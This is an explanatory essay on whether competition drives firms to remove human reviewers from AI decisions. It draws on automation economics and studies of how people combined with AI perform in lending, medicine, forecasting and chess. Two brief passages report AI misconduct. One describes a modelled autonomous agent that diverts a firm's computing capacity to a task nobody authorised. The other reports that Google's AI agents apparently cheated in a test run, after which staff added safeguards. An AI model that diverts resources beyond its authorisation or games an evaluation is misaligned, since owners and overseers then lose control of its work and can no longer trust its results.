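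Economists and others have since built models that do part of what he asked for. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) comes closest to his contract idea. It models a whole economy, with wages and prices, in which firm owners hand their AI capacity to an autonomous agent. The agent divides the capacity between useful work and a task that nobody authorised. It values both the firm's expected profit and a score from the unauthorised task. Every diversion costs the firm income, which gives investors some reason to prevent it. The agent also diverts less if it has a stake in the firm's business, for instance because the firm's revenue pays for its computing. But when the diversion harms other firms, investors may ignore part of the cost, as with the uncharged harm in the banking game.

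*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) comes closest to modelling the other half of the game. In its model, a firm that automates saves on wages, but laid-off workers buy less from every firm. Each firm counts its own savings and ignores most of the lost demand, so "no firm can afford to be the one that holds back". The trap is worst in industries with many small firms and very capable AI, presumably because a dominant firm would bear more of the lost demand itself. If only one country taxed automation, firms might move it abroad, as in Critch's third story. The model covers layoffs rather than approvals, and it assumes one sector, one period and identical firms. It supports the logic of the competition argument but doesn't show that human review costs firms enough to set off the trap.

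*From Firms to Computation* (2025) takes an evolutionary approach, treating AI agents as units that copy themselves and that firms select for accurate predictions and profit, while selection also acts on larger groups. In this account, institutions can bring the agents' behaviour into line, partly through the design principles that Elinor Ostrom found in communities that share a resource. Hendrycks's conclusion then depends on how strong those institutions are, which nobody has yet measured for AI.

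Cowen later raised a different objection to Kulveit and colleagues, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes and answers in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. Cowen asked when humans had ever been in control, and thought AI systems were unlikely to collude against people. He expected "checks and balances forever". Mowshowitz replied that the argument doesn't require collusion, because rivalry forces each firm to put its AI system in charge. He is right about this, since two AI lenders can keep each other in check without either bringing back a human loan officer. But Mowshowitz also assumes that owners who give up control of their systems will beat owners who keep it. The model of diverted capacity gives a reason to doubt this, because an owner who gives up control may lose income when the agent pursues its other interests.

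### Do reckless firms fail first?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that any such change would be slow. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society over decades. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, until owners redesigned their buildings around it and retrained their workers.

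Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where errors do the most harm. In earlier work with colleagues, they listed about 50 uses of statistical prediction to make decisions about individuals, such as estimating the risk that someone will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most relied on simple, decades-old methods. One reason is that complex systems fail in ways that tests don't reveal. Epic, a health software company, sold a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected what doctors already knew.

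A hospital that had let this tool decide alone would not have gained the reward for delegating first. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence suggests that firms in dangerous fields already face something like the charge of 3, partly from their own failures and partly from regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration. Public anger can add to that charge. Nuclear accidents caused local damage, but the backlash in many countries held back the firms that built reactors.

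A reckless firm's failure saves its careful rivals only if it happens soon enough. If a lender's unchecked loans take five years to go bad, the lender may spend those years undercutting banks that review theirs, and some of those banks may close before it does. Firms are much more likely to be careful when failures appear at once, as in a crash, than when they build up slowly.

The list of 50 uses shows that institutions are slow to adopt advanced AI, but it doesn't show that they keep decisions with people. A clerk who applies an old formula for who gets insurance may have no more say in the outcome than one who applies a new AI model.

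Slow adoption also affects when people lose their part in decisions more than whether they do. Factories did eventually adopt electricity. Kulveit and colleagues give no timetable, so decades of delay would not refute their argument, though governments would have longer to decide who should be liable for errors. The two sides also have different kinds of AI in mind. Narayanan and Kapoor describe AI that is far more advanced than today's but not superintelligent. They consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, an incoherent idea. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, objects that they underestimate how much superintelligent AI would change.

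Kapoor and Narayanan have since kept to their view that adoption will be slow. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* warned readers not to accept it just because OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed them. By the same reasoning, one impressive model isn't enough to refute it. In May 2026 they restated their case in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, but made an exception for attackers, who can do harm with AI without going through an organisation's slow process of adopting it. A company that must defend itself against such attackers can't assume it has time just because its competitors are cautious.

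### What firms have done so far

Paul Cheek, a senior lecturer at MIT, presents the competition argument as business advice in *No One Works Here* (2026). MIT Sloan published an excerpt that August as *‘No One Works Here’ urges firms to replace human bottlenecks*. Cheek writes that the companies most likely to fall behind are those that insist on a human in the loop "for decisions that a machine could have made yesterday". Kulveit and colleagues make almost the same prediction, but as a warning. Cheek limits his advice to decisions that might not need a person, which leaves managers to judge which those are.

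The excerpt shows that managers face this pressure from people they are likely to trust, but not that firms with human reviewers have fallen behind their competitors. To show that, researchers would have to compare similar firms that differ in how much they let AI decide, and track their profits and errors long enough to catch failures that develop slowly.

Surveys of AI use don't settle the question either. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but their use amounted to only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. These figures are now old, and they measure use rather than delegation. They include an officer who asks a chatbot to summarise a file and then decides for herself, but may miss a bank that pays out loans automatically, because its employees may spend no working hours using the AI. A better survey would ask firms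 which decisions take effect without anyone's approval, and how often the remaining reviewers overrule the AI.

Firms' claims about how much they delegate to AI also need checking. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues pointed out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long. Google said that the final run needed no further human guidance, but it didn't define what counted as intervention. After the agents apparently cheated in an earlier run, staff added safeguards and started again. Google had an interest in showing that people did little, and much of their work came before the run it advertised.

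## Is a slow human step removed, or does it hold everything else back?

How much a bank loses by keeping its loan officer depends on how fast the rest of the work is. Suppose clerks spend 180 minutes collecting and checking documents for a loan, and the officer then spends 20 minutes judging the file. The bank now buys an AI system that does the clerks' work 100 times faster but doesn't change the officer's.

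### The same twenty minutes

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer design, gives the effect of such a partial improvement on the whole. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole speeds up by this factor:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

For the bank, p is 0.9 and s is 100:

1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.009) ≈ 9.2

The clerks' 180 minutes shrink to 1.8, the officer still takes twenty, and the applicant has an answer after 21.8 minutes. The officer's share of the total time rises from 10 percent to about 92 percent. Making the system another ten times faster would save only about a minute and a half more. Even if the system were instantaneous, the officer's twenty minutes would remain, so the whole process can never become more than ten times faster than it was at first.

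Read this way, the law limits what AI can do for the bank. But the same figures show that the bank has a growing reason to replace the officer. Before the bank automated the clerks' work, a machine that did the officer's part 100 times faster would have cut the time for a loan from 200 minutes to about 180, which few applicants would notice. Now the same machine would cut it from 21.8 minutes to two.

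The machine saves 19.8 minutes in both cases, but the ratio has changed. That matters only in some situations, such as when a rival answers in two minutes or when each decision has to wait for the one before. A chain of 100 such decisions takes 36 hours with the officer and a little over three without her.

The bank could also put more people on the slow step. It used to need nine clerks for every officer, and those ten people handled 24 loans a day. If the clerks can learn to judge files, ten officers could handle 240 a day, provided enough people want to borrow. More people would then take part in lending decisions than before the bank bought the system. Software teams face a similar choice when AI writes code faster than colleagues can review it.

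The bank may automate the officer's step. It may leave the step to people, who gain pay and perhaps influence because everything else waits for them. Or it may limit its AI system to the number of files that officers can properly supervise. Amdahl's law can't predict which the bank will choose, because it deals only with time and assumes that the officer always needs twenty minutes. The choice also depends on how good her judgment is, what she costs and whether a machine can do her part at all.

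### When one bad step spoils the product

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer published a model in which quality matters more than speed. He named it after the O-ring, the type of seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Kremer assumed that a firm can't make up for poor work at one step by doing more of another, so the qualities of the steps multiply:

value of product = full value × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

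Each q lies between 0, for a step that makes the product worthless, and 1, for a step done perfectly. A product with a full value of $1,000 and ten steps, all done by people at a quality of 0.9, is worth $349. If machines take over nine of the steps and raise their quality to 0.99, it is worth $822. Training the remaining person from 0.9 to 0.95 would then add $46, compared with $19 when people did all ten steps, so her work matters more than it did.

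Replacing her matters more too. A machine with a quality of 0.99 would have added $35 in her place before and now adds $82. A machine with a quality of 0.8 would have cost the firm $39 and now costs it $91. Better machines elsewhere magnify the effect of any difference in quality between her and her replacement. Under Amdahl's law, removing any slow step helps, but in Kremer's model it helps only if the replacement does the work at least as well, or is enough cheaper to make up for doing it worse.

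In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply this to workers who do several tasks. They assume each worker has a fixed amount of time, so when a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the others and do them better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the "focus" mechanism.

A simple case with invented numbers shows how it works. A worker has one hour for two tasks, and the quality of each equals the share of the hour she gives it. The product's full value is $100. If she splits her time evenly, it is worth 0.5 × 0.5 × $100, or $25. A machine with a quality of 0.6 beats her at both tasks, so comparing them task by task suggests that the machine should do both. The product would then be worth $36. But if the machine does one task and she spends the whole hour on the other, it is worth $60. Suppose she costs $20:

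| Machine's quality | Firm's gain if she keeps one task | Firm's gain if the machine does both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | $40 | $36 |
| 0.7 | $50 | $49 |
| 0.8 | $60 | $64 |

The machine improves gradually, but somewhere between 0.7 and 0.8 the worker goes from a full hour's work to none. Gans and Goldfarb similarly find that firms automate in jumps and may have to automate several tasks together. They also find that partial automation can raise workers' income by making the tasks left to people more valuable. Common indices of how "exposed" a job is to AI add up its tasks one by one, so by their argument these indices overstate job losses.

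For the loan officer, the good outcome depends on how the bank uses the time the machine saves. If it lets her spend longer on each file, a machine has to beat her best judgment to replace her. If it sends her more files instead, she again has only twelve seconds for each, and a fairly poor machine may do as well as she does.

### Weak links in a whole economy

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, extend the idea from one product to the American economy. They treat tasks as weak links, so the scarcest task limits total output. Their key number is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. Their main estimates set σ at 0.3.

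They ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some of the tasks and nothing else changed. If the economy spends a share c of its income on those tasks, output grows by this factor:

gain = (1 ÷ (1 − c)) raised to the power σ ÷ (1 − σ)

When σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1 and the formula has the same form as the ceiling in Amdahl's law, with shares of spending in place of shares of time. Jones and Tonetti apply it to all cognitive work that people could do remotely at a computer, which they put at about a third of the economy. Infinite productivity in that work would raise output by half if σ is 0.5, and by less than a fifth if σ is 0.3.

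Deciding what to do may be one of the weak links. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He concludes that growth can't speed up much until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. On this account, AI can do only so much while people make those decisions, and leaving the decisions with them means giving up a great deal of growth.

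Jones and Tonetti's historical analysis suggests that economies usually remove such steps. They estimate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, American private business would have lost at least 87 percent of its later productivity growth. Machines improved much faster than people, so most of the growth came from moving tasks from people to machines. The estimate is rough. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to judge which tasks firms had automated and when, a method they call "heroic", and the loss falls to 57 percent if σ is 0.1. Most of those tasks, such as threshing grain, involved little authority over other people, so this history is better evidence about work than about decision-making.

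Jones and Tonetti simulate a future economy in which automation also speeds up research. If machines eventually do every task, growth explodes. If people must always do a few percent of the tasks, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti set at half a percent a year. In the simulation based on the past record of private business, these two futures look the same for about 75 years, so people living in that economy couldn't tell from growth figures whether the last human steps would disappear.

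The simulation is very sensitive to how fast machines improve. When it uses the private-business record, people are only 13 percent richer in 2060 than they would be on the old trend. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent a year by 2040. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement about AI and growth to how seriously each side takes weak links. The blogger Bayesian Investor replies from the optimists' side in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), and expects automation to come earlier than Jones allows and growth to reach at least 30 percent by 2040. Both sides can agree that people hold back growth while they do essential tasks, but they disagree about how long people will keep doing them.

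### Work that growth cannot do without

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out what follows if machines can eventually do everything. Pascual Restrepo is an economist at Yale who also sits on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic, as he discloses. He assumes that a finite amount of computing power is enough for any kind of work, including physical and social work, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. The amount of any task that gets done is then:

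X = L + Q/α

L is human labour, Q is the computing power used for the task, and α is the computing power needed to replace one unit of human work. Because the labour and computing terms are added, machines can replace people in every task, given enough computing power.

Restrepo uses "bottleneck" in a special sense, to mean work that must keep expanding for the economy to keep growing, or else its value rises without limit. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed amount while the economy grows. His tentative examples of bottleneck work include energy, science, national security and "decision making". His examples of supplementary work include crafts, hospitality and the work of judges.

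He concludes that the economy will eventually automate all bottleneck work. Suppose machines did all the engineering and people made all the decisions. The amount of engineering would keep doubling, while the number of decisions stayed fixed by the number of people. At some point, computing power would add more to output if firms used it for decisions instead of engineering, so they would move it there. People could still make some decisions, but machines would make most of them.

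In Restrepo's model, the cost of the computing power needed to do a person's work caps that person's wage. If $50 of computing power can judge a loan file as well as a loan officer does, no bank will pay her more than $50 to judge it. Until machines can do her work, she may earn far more because her skill is scarce, but that premium disappears once they can. Restrepo argues that people can't escape the cap by specializing in what they do relatively best, as a small country can when it trades with a large one, because a big enough trading partner produces both goods and sets their relative price. Total wages in the model end up higher than before AI, but their share of income falls towards zero. If AI systems have 99 times the computing power needed to replace all human work, workers receive at most 1 percent of income.

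The conclusion follows from the assumptions, so critics have challenged the assumptions. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, doubt that computing power can grow so freely and note that scarce minerals might limit growth instead. Even where automation is possible, it may cost too much. They cite an estimate that people would remain cheaper for decades at many tasks computer vision could already do, even if the cost of automation halved every year. That estimate probably has little bearing on loan files, since a language model that can read one can read the next at almost no extra cost.

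Thompson and colleagues also argue that no amount of computing power can replace some workers, such as athletes, because being human is part of the product. Humans may also remain in some decisions because the law can require a human judge or a human signature, however good the machines become. But pressure to change such a law grows as the other steps get faster. When clerks took 180 minutes over each loan, a rule that an officer must approve it added little to the wait. Once AI does the clerks' work, the same rule makes the process almost eleven times slower than it could be, so banks have much more reason to lobby against it.

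Judges in Restrepo's model have a weaker kind of protection, because it rests on economics, not on whether people ought to judge one another. They keep deciding cases because growth doesn't depend on more rulings and because judges cost less than the computing power that would replace them.

### Why good pay does not secure a say

A person whose work holds up everything else has bargaining power, which she may use to gain influence as well as money. A loan officer whom the bank can't replace could refuse to sign until it changed its lending rules. But scarce human work may carry no authority. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for at least several decades, including negotiating a delicate business deal, but also rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. In their scenario where some tasks stay human permanently, nearly all income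 eventually goes to workers, but those workers could be well-paid carers and electricians while machines decide matters such as who gets a loan.

Even when the scarce step is an approval, the bank may be paying for a signature rather than a judgment. Suppose the law requires a licensed officer to approve each loan, and few people have the licence. Officers' wages rise, but the bank can still send each of them 2,400 files a day and dismiss anyone who refuses too many, as long as it can find another licence holder who will sign. Part of the officer's pay then compensates her for taking the blame when a loan goes wrong.

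High pay also gives firms more reason to automate her work. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm switches a task to machines as soon as they become cheaper than people, so every rise in her wage makes the switch happen sooner. Her influence would last longer if it came from something other than scarcity, such as a vote, a share in the company or a legal right to refuse.

Workers' pay may depend on their political influence, rather than the other way round. Restrepo assumes that workers are paid what they add to output. Thompson and colleagues object that if the owners of AI firms gain overwhelming political power, they could change the rules for sharing income. Workers who had lost their influence over those rules might then lose the wages that Restrepo's model predicts.

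### Slowing AI down to human speed

Naito (2026) argues in *The Supervision Paradox* for limiting AI to what people can supervise, but only in fields where errors have severe consequences and nobody can formally check whether an answer is right, such as difficult medical judgments and national security. The preprint presents one author's position, has not been peer reviewed, and was funded by UTIE Instruments, with which Naito is affiliated. Its curves are illustrations rather than data.

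The argument is that human review becomes nominal when the law holds people responsible for what AI systems produce, but competition pushes the volume of output past what people can check in a day. Reviewers then become what the researcher M. C. Elish called "moral crumple zones", people who absorb the blame for a system they don't really control. Naito adds that people who read a lot of AI text come to see its patterns as normal, so they notice fewer errors even when they pay attention. Since few people see the errors, few complain, and the firm keeps expanding its use of AI until a disaster brings lawsuits and sudden restrictions.

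Naito regards legal responsibility and human capacity as fixed, which leaves only the volume to adjust:

permitted volume = the smaller of what AI can produce and what people can check

In practice, this would mean limiting how many cases each reviewer may approve per day and banning batch approvals. Reviewers would also switch regularly between kinds of task, and firms would cap the share of a process that AI may handle. Naito expects that as AI improves, it will be used less as an independent decision-maker in these fields.

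Naito thinks better AI doesn't solve the problem, because volume may grow faster than the error rate falls. Suppose a drug regulator receives 1,000 applications a year and wrongly approves a harmful drug in 0.1 percent of cases, or one a year. If AI raises the number of applications to 100,000 and cuts the error rate to 0.01 percent, the regulator approves ten harmful drugs a year. Naito reports a surge in applications at the Japan Patent Office, where monthly filings rose to about 82,000 in December 2025, some 2.7 times the month before, and attributes it to AI drafting tools.

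But the drug example includes only the harm. A hundred times as many applications might also bring a hundred times as many useful drugs, and each approved drug would be less likely to be harmful than before. Even if each person's capacity is fixed, a regulator can increase the total amount of checking by hiring more reviewers, as the bank could, although experts are expensive and take years to train. Naito's argument is stronger where a single error could do damage that no number of good decisions would make up for.

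A limit at human speed also sacrifices less efficiency than it may seem to. The bank that lets AI prepare the files but gives its officer her full twenty minutes still answers about nine times faster than before, though it gives up the further gain from removing her. Naito calls the limit a "rational equilibrium" but admits that some firms will accept a small chance of a serious accident in exchange for efficiency, so somebody would have to impose the limit on all of them.

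The proposal also assumes that a reviewer with enough time will catch errors that the AI system misses. Naito considers the objection that AI may make fewer errors than people, and replies that nobody can know the AI's true error rate in advance where answers can't be checked. But nobody can know the reviewer's error rate in those cases either. If she catches nothing that the system misses, the applicant waits twenty minutes for no benefit.

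## Do people still improve decisions that an AI could make alone?

In many fields the right answer eventually becomes known, so researchers can count how many of an AI system's errors a person corrects and how many of its right answers the person changes to wrong ones.

### Errors corrected and answers spoiled

A reviewer makes an AI system's decisions more accurate only if she corrects more errors than she introduces. Suppose a loan officer reviews 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, catches 60 percent of the system's errors, and wrongly overturns 2 percent of its right answers.

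| System's accuracy | Errors | Corrected | Right answers | Spoiled | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 30 | 950 | 19 | 11 more right |
| 99% | 10 | 6 | 990 | about 20 | about 14 fewer right |

The officer works equally well in both cases, but the better system leaves her fewer errors to correct and slightly more right answers to spoil. In general, she helps if:

(1 − a) × c > a × s

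Here a is the system's accuracy, c is the share of its errors that the officer corrects, and s is the share of its right answers that she changes to wrong ones. Her corrections and her mistakes balance when a equals c ÷ (c + s). For this officer that is 0.6 ÷ 0.62, so she no longer improves the results once the system is right about 96.8 percent of the time.

The bank may not notice that the officer's review lowers the number of right decisions. With her reviewing, the better system still raises that number from 961 to 976, which looks like a good result. The bank would have to test the system without her to learn that it gets 990 right on its own.

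This count treats all errors as equally serious. With the 99 percent system, the officer still does more good than harm if the errors she corrects are more than 3.3 times as harmful as the ones she introduces. She can also help by reviewing only the cases the system marks as uncertain. If it marks 50 of 1,000 cases, and those include 8 of its 10 errors, she corrects about five errors and makes about one right decision wrong. The other 950 decisions take effect without her review.

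Her two rates may also change as the system improves. The last few errors may be the hardest to spot, and a reviewer who seldom finds one may develop automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. Or she may learn to trust the system and change fewer right answers to wrong ones.

### The average over many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023, with 370 effect sizes in total. It compared results measured on different scales using Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two groups in standard deviations. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

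People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI to begin with (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

In one set of experiments in the analysis, the AI was 73 percent accurate both at identifying birds in photographs and at detecting fake hotel reviews. People alone identified 81 percent of the birds correctly, and 90 percent with the AI's help. On the reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI's help, so they would have done better by accepting every recommendation. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

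Most of these experiments predate ChatGPT-style systems. *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers' October 2026 follow-up on generative AI, covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes come from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and in those, people with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. The confidence intervals of the two analyses overlap, so it isn't clear that this gap has grown. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong.

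The averages mostly describe cases in which the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. More than 95 percent of the combinations in the 2024 analysis worked this way. In the newer analysis, people and AI did better when they divided a task between them, although those experiments may also differ in other ways.

### Doctors, models and both together

Several medical trials have compared doctors, AI systems and the two together on the same cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* recounts a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use a language model. Their median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76 percent, against 74 percent for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

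Doctors gain more when the procedure makes them engage with the AI's reasoning. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a trial of 70 clinicians in which the clinician and the AI each assessed the case, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians reached 85 percent accuracy when the AI gave its opinion first and 82 percent when they gave theirs first, compared with 75 percent using their usual resources. The AI alone scored 90 percent, which wasn't significantly different from the assisted clinicians' scores.

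| Task | People alone | People with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird photographs | 81% | 90% | 73% |
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 69% | 73% |
| Diagnosis, 50 physicians | 74% | 76% | about 90% |
| Diagnosis, 70 clinicians | 75% | 82–85% | 90% |

Only the bird-watchers, who were better than the AI to start with, improved on it.

Choosing tests and treatments is a different skill from diagnosing a disease. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* summarises a trial of 92 physicians in which GPT-4 raised scores on such decisions by 6.5 points but added about two minutes per case.

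In *First, do NOHARM* (2025, since updated), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues gave 101 American generalist physicians six cases each from consultations with specialists. The physicians could use GPT-5.4 in two cases, any tool they liked in another two, and no AI in the rest. Access to AI improved their plans, but assisted physicians still scored below leading models working alone. Those who used the AI averaged fewer than two exchanges with it and often left out its good suggestions.

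The physicians also thought of things that GPT-5.4 missed. Wu and colleagues calculated that if each physician had added all the model's recommendations to her own plan, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' or the model's alone. This is good evidence that doctors and AI make different errors. But a computer could merge the two lists, so the doctor would be contributing ideas but not necessarily making the decision.

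*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller study by Google researchers in which nine primary care physicians wrote plans for 200 invented patients, then revised them after seeing an AI's recommendation. The share of plans that followed medical guidelines rose from 50.5 to 70 percent. In specialist cases, which were furthest from the physicians' usual work, it doubled from about 30 to 60 percent. Because these figures compare physicians' plans before and after AI help, they don't show whether a physician improves on the AI's own recommendations.

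Better treatment plans may not make patients healthier. Bergamaschi and colleagues cite a primary care trial in which AI help improved the plans but didn't significantly reduce treatment failures within 14 days.

### Why people waste good advice

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues looked for the cause among professional radiologists. Their data, reused in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026), contain assessments of 324 chest X-rays by 227 radiologists. Seeing the AI's prediction did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, because they gave it too little weight and treated it as independent of their own reading. If a radiologist and an AI both suspect pneumonia because of the same faint shadow, their agreement is weaker evidence than two separate signs would be.

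*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) measured how people respond when an AI contradicts them, using over 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis, deepfake detection and predictions of whether a defendant would be arrested again. The AI was right in 77 percent of cases. People switched to its answer only 34 percent of the time when it correctly contradicted them, and kept their own answer 80 percent of the time when they were right and it was wrong.

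These averages give a rough test of the condition for complementarity. In 1,000 cases, the AI correctly contradicts the person about 210 times, and she rejects its answer in about 139 of them. It wrongly contradicts her about 130 times, and she rejects its answer in about 104. Because she overrides more right answers than wrong ones, she ends up with about 35 fewer correct answers than the AI would give alone. People in these experiments were quite good at rejecting bad advice, but they also rejected good advice too often.

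Berger and colleagues propose that the person and the AI decide without seeing each other's answers, and that a second person decides when they disagree. This method beat the usual arrangement in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. By the same rough arithmetic, it corrects about as many errors as it introduces, so it performs about as well as the AI alone. It also needs a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases.

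This procedure amounts to a majority vote of two people and an AI, so it beats the AI alone if the two people correct the AI's mistakes more often than they overrule its right answers. If each person is right 90 percent of the time and all errors are independent, the vote is more accurate than any AI that is less than about 98.8 percent accurate, so people can improve the decisions of an AI that is more accurate than they are. But people and AI tend to find the same cases hard. The second person rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47 percent of the time, compared with the 90 percent expected from a 90 percent accurate person making independent errors.

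Some studies of medical images report that combining separate human and AI judgments improves accuracy. In *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound*, senior clinicians were 96.8 percent accurate, the AI 97 percent, and a formula that averaged their confidence 98.1 percent. The AI's figure comes from a different mix of data, so the formula's one-point advantage over the AI is uncertain. *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025) also found that an AI model became more accurate with radiologists' support.

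Another option is to divide the cases between people and the AI. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, concluded from a fact-checking experiment that the AI should decide the cases where its confidence is high and leave the uncertain ones to people. Showing people the AI's prediction in the uncertain cases added almost nothing. Dividing cases this way works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, and Wu and colleagues warn that medical models can't reliably flag uncertain predictions.

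In ordinary hospital work, doctors overrule AI less often over time. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists who read 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs while a hospital system introduced an AI tool. The radiologists rejected 30 percent of the clots it flagged in the first year, but only 12 percent by the second. They may have learned that the tool was usually right, or stopped checking as carefully.

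Follow-up scans give some evidence of whether the radiologist or the AI was right, but only about 4 percent of patients had them. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot and the AI had not, neither a radiologist nor the AI found a clot in 54 percent of the follow-up scans done within 30 days. The radiologist may have been wrong the first time, or treatment may have dissolved the clot.

### Forecasts and stock orders

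Language models are now competitive with human forecasters, according to *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026). They can also help people forecast. Philipp Schoenegger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues asked 991 people six questions about future events and found that those with an advanced AI assistant were about a quarter more accurate than those with a weaker one. An assistant deliberately made overconfident helped almost as much. Because the study compared people with other people, it shows that AI improves human forecasts but not that people improve the AI's.

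Companies have long let staff adjust computer-generated sales forecasts. An older study of four supply-chain companies found that small adjustments tended to make the forecasts worse and large ones to make them better. One plausible reason is that people make large changes when they know something specific, such as a coming promotion, and small ones on a hunch.

Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, found that people working with an AI managed stock better than either the AI alone or people without it. In their classroom experiment, 69 participants ran a shop's inventory in a game based on real sales data. The AI alone, a language model with a standard ordering formula, earned a normalised profit of 0.482. Participants who had only the formula earned 0.466. Those who read the AI's recommendation and reasoning before placing each order earned 0.534, about 11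 percent more than the AI alone. They helped most when the AI made an identifiable mistake, such as failing to detect that a shipment had gone missing.

In another version of the game, the AI placed the orders and participants gave it strategic guidance every four periods. They earned 0.464, slightly less than the AI earned alone. This is weak evidence against the idea that people contribute most by setting direction. But the game's goal was fixed in advance, which left participants little direction to set, and a classroom game may not predict how experienced managers would do.

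### The chess analogy

Optimists often point to chess as proof that a person with a computer beats a computer alone. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where both could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3 because the computers helped Topalov, the weaker player, avoid many mistakes.

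In 2005 an online "freestyle" chess tournament allowed any mixture of people and machines. Strong players with ordinary laptops did better than Hydra, a purpose-built supercomputer. But two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the tournament. They ran three computers at once and had a good method for deciding which one to consult. Kasparov concluded in a 2010 essay that weak players with a machine and a good process could beat a strong computer, and could even beat strong players who had a machine but a worse process.

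Chess programs, called engines, kept improving by searching further ahead and later by using neural networks to judge positions. Strong players could once improve an engine's play, but in a game of normal length, even the world champion would now usually make it worse by overruling the engine, spoiling good moves more often than correcting bad ones. The same is true of the loan officer once her system is 99 percent accurate.

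People still play correspondence chess, where players have days to consider a move and the international federation allows engines. A player's job is now to direct the search for moves instead of finding them herself. She chooses the opening, decides which lines the engines should analyse for hours, and compares their evaluations when they differ. She may also recognise that a position is blocked, so the large advantage an engine shows can never be turned into progress. It is hard to measure how much she adds, because most top-level games end in draws.

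Chess is a poor guide to lending or medicine. Its rules never change, both players agree on what counts as winning, and games end within hours, so an engine can learn from millions of them. Both players can also see the whole board. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower will repay, and it never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. A recession can also make the bank's old data misleading.

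These differences could delay the point at which AI no longer benefits from human help in such fields, and they make that point harder to recognise. A chess player can test an engine against a human-computer team in a weekend, but a bank might keep its officer for years after she has started making its decisions worse, or dismiss her while she is still useful.

### What the AI doesn't know, and what people want

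People are more likely to improve an AI's decisions when they have information it lacks. The radiologists who gained nothing from the AI's predictions did improve when they saw the patient's clinical history. In the latest version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues therefore argue that full automation may not be best when people have such information. For example, a loan officer might know that the town's largest employer is about to close, even if the applicant's file doesn't mention it.

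This advantage can disappear once somebody writes the information down. If the officer adds a note about the closure to the file, the system can take it into account, and the bank then needs her to supply information but no longer to judge the application. She keeps her advantage longer when the information is hard to put into words, or when applicants will share it only with a person they trust.

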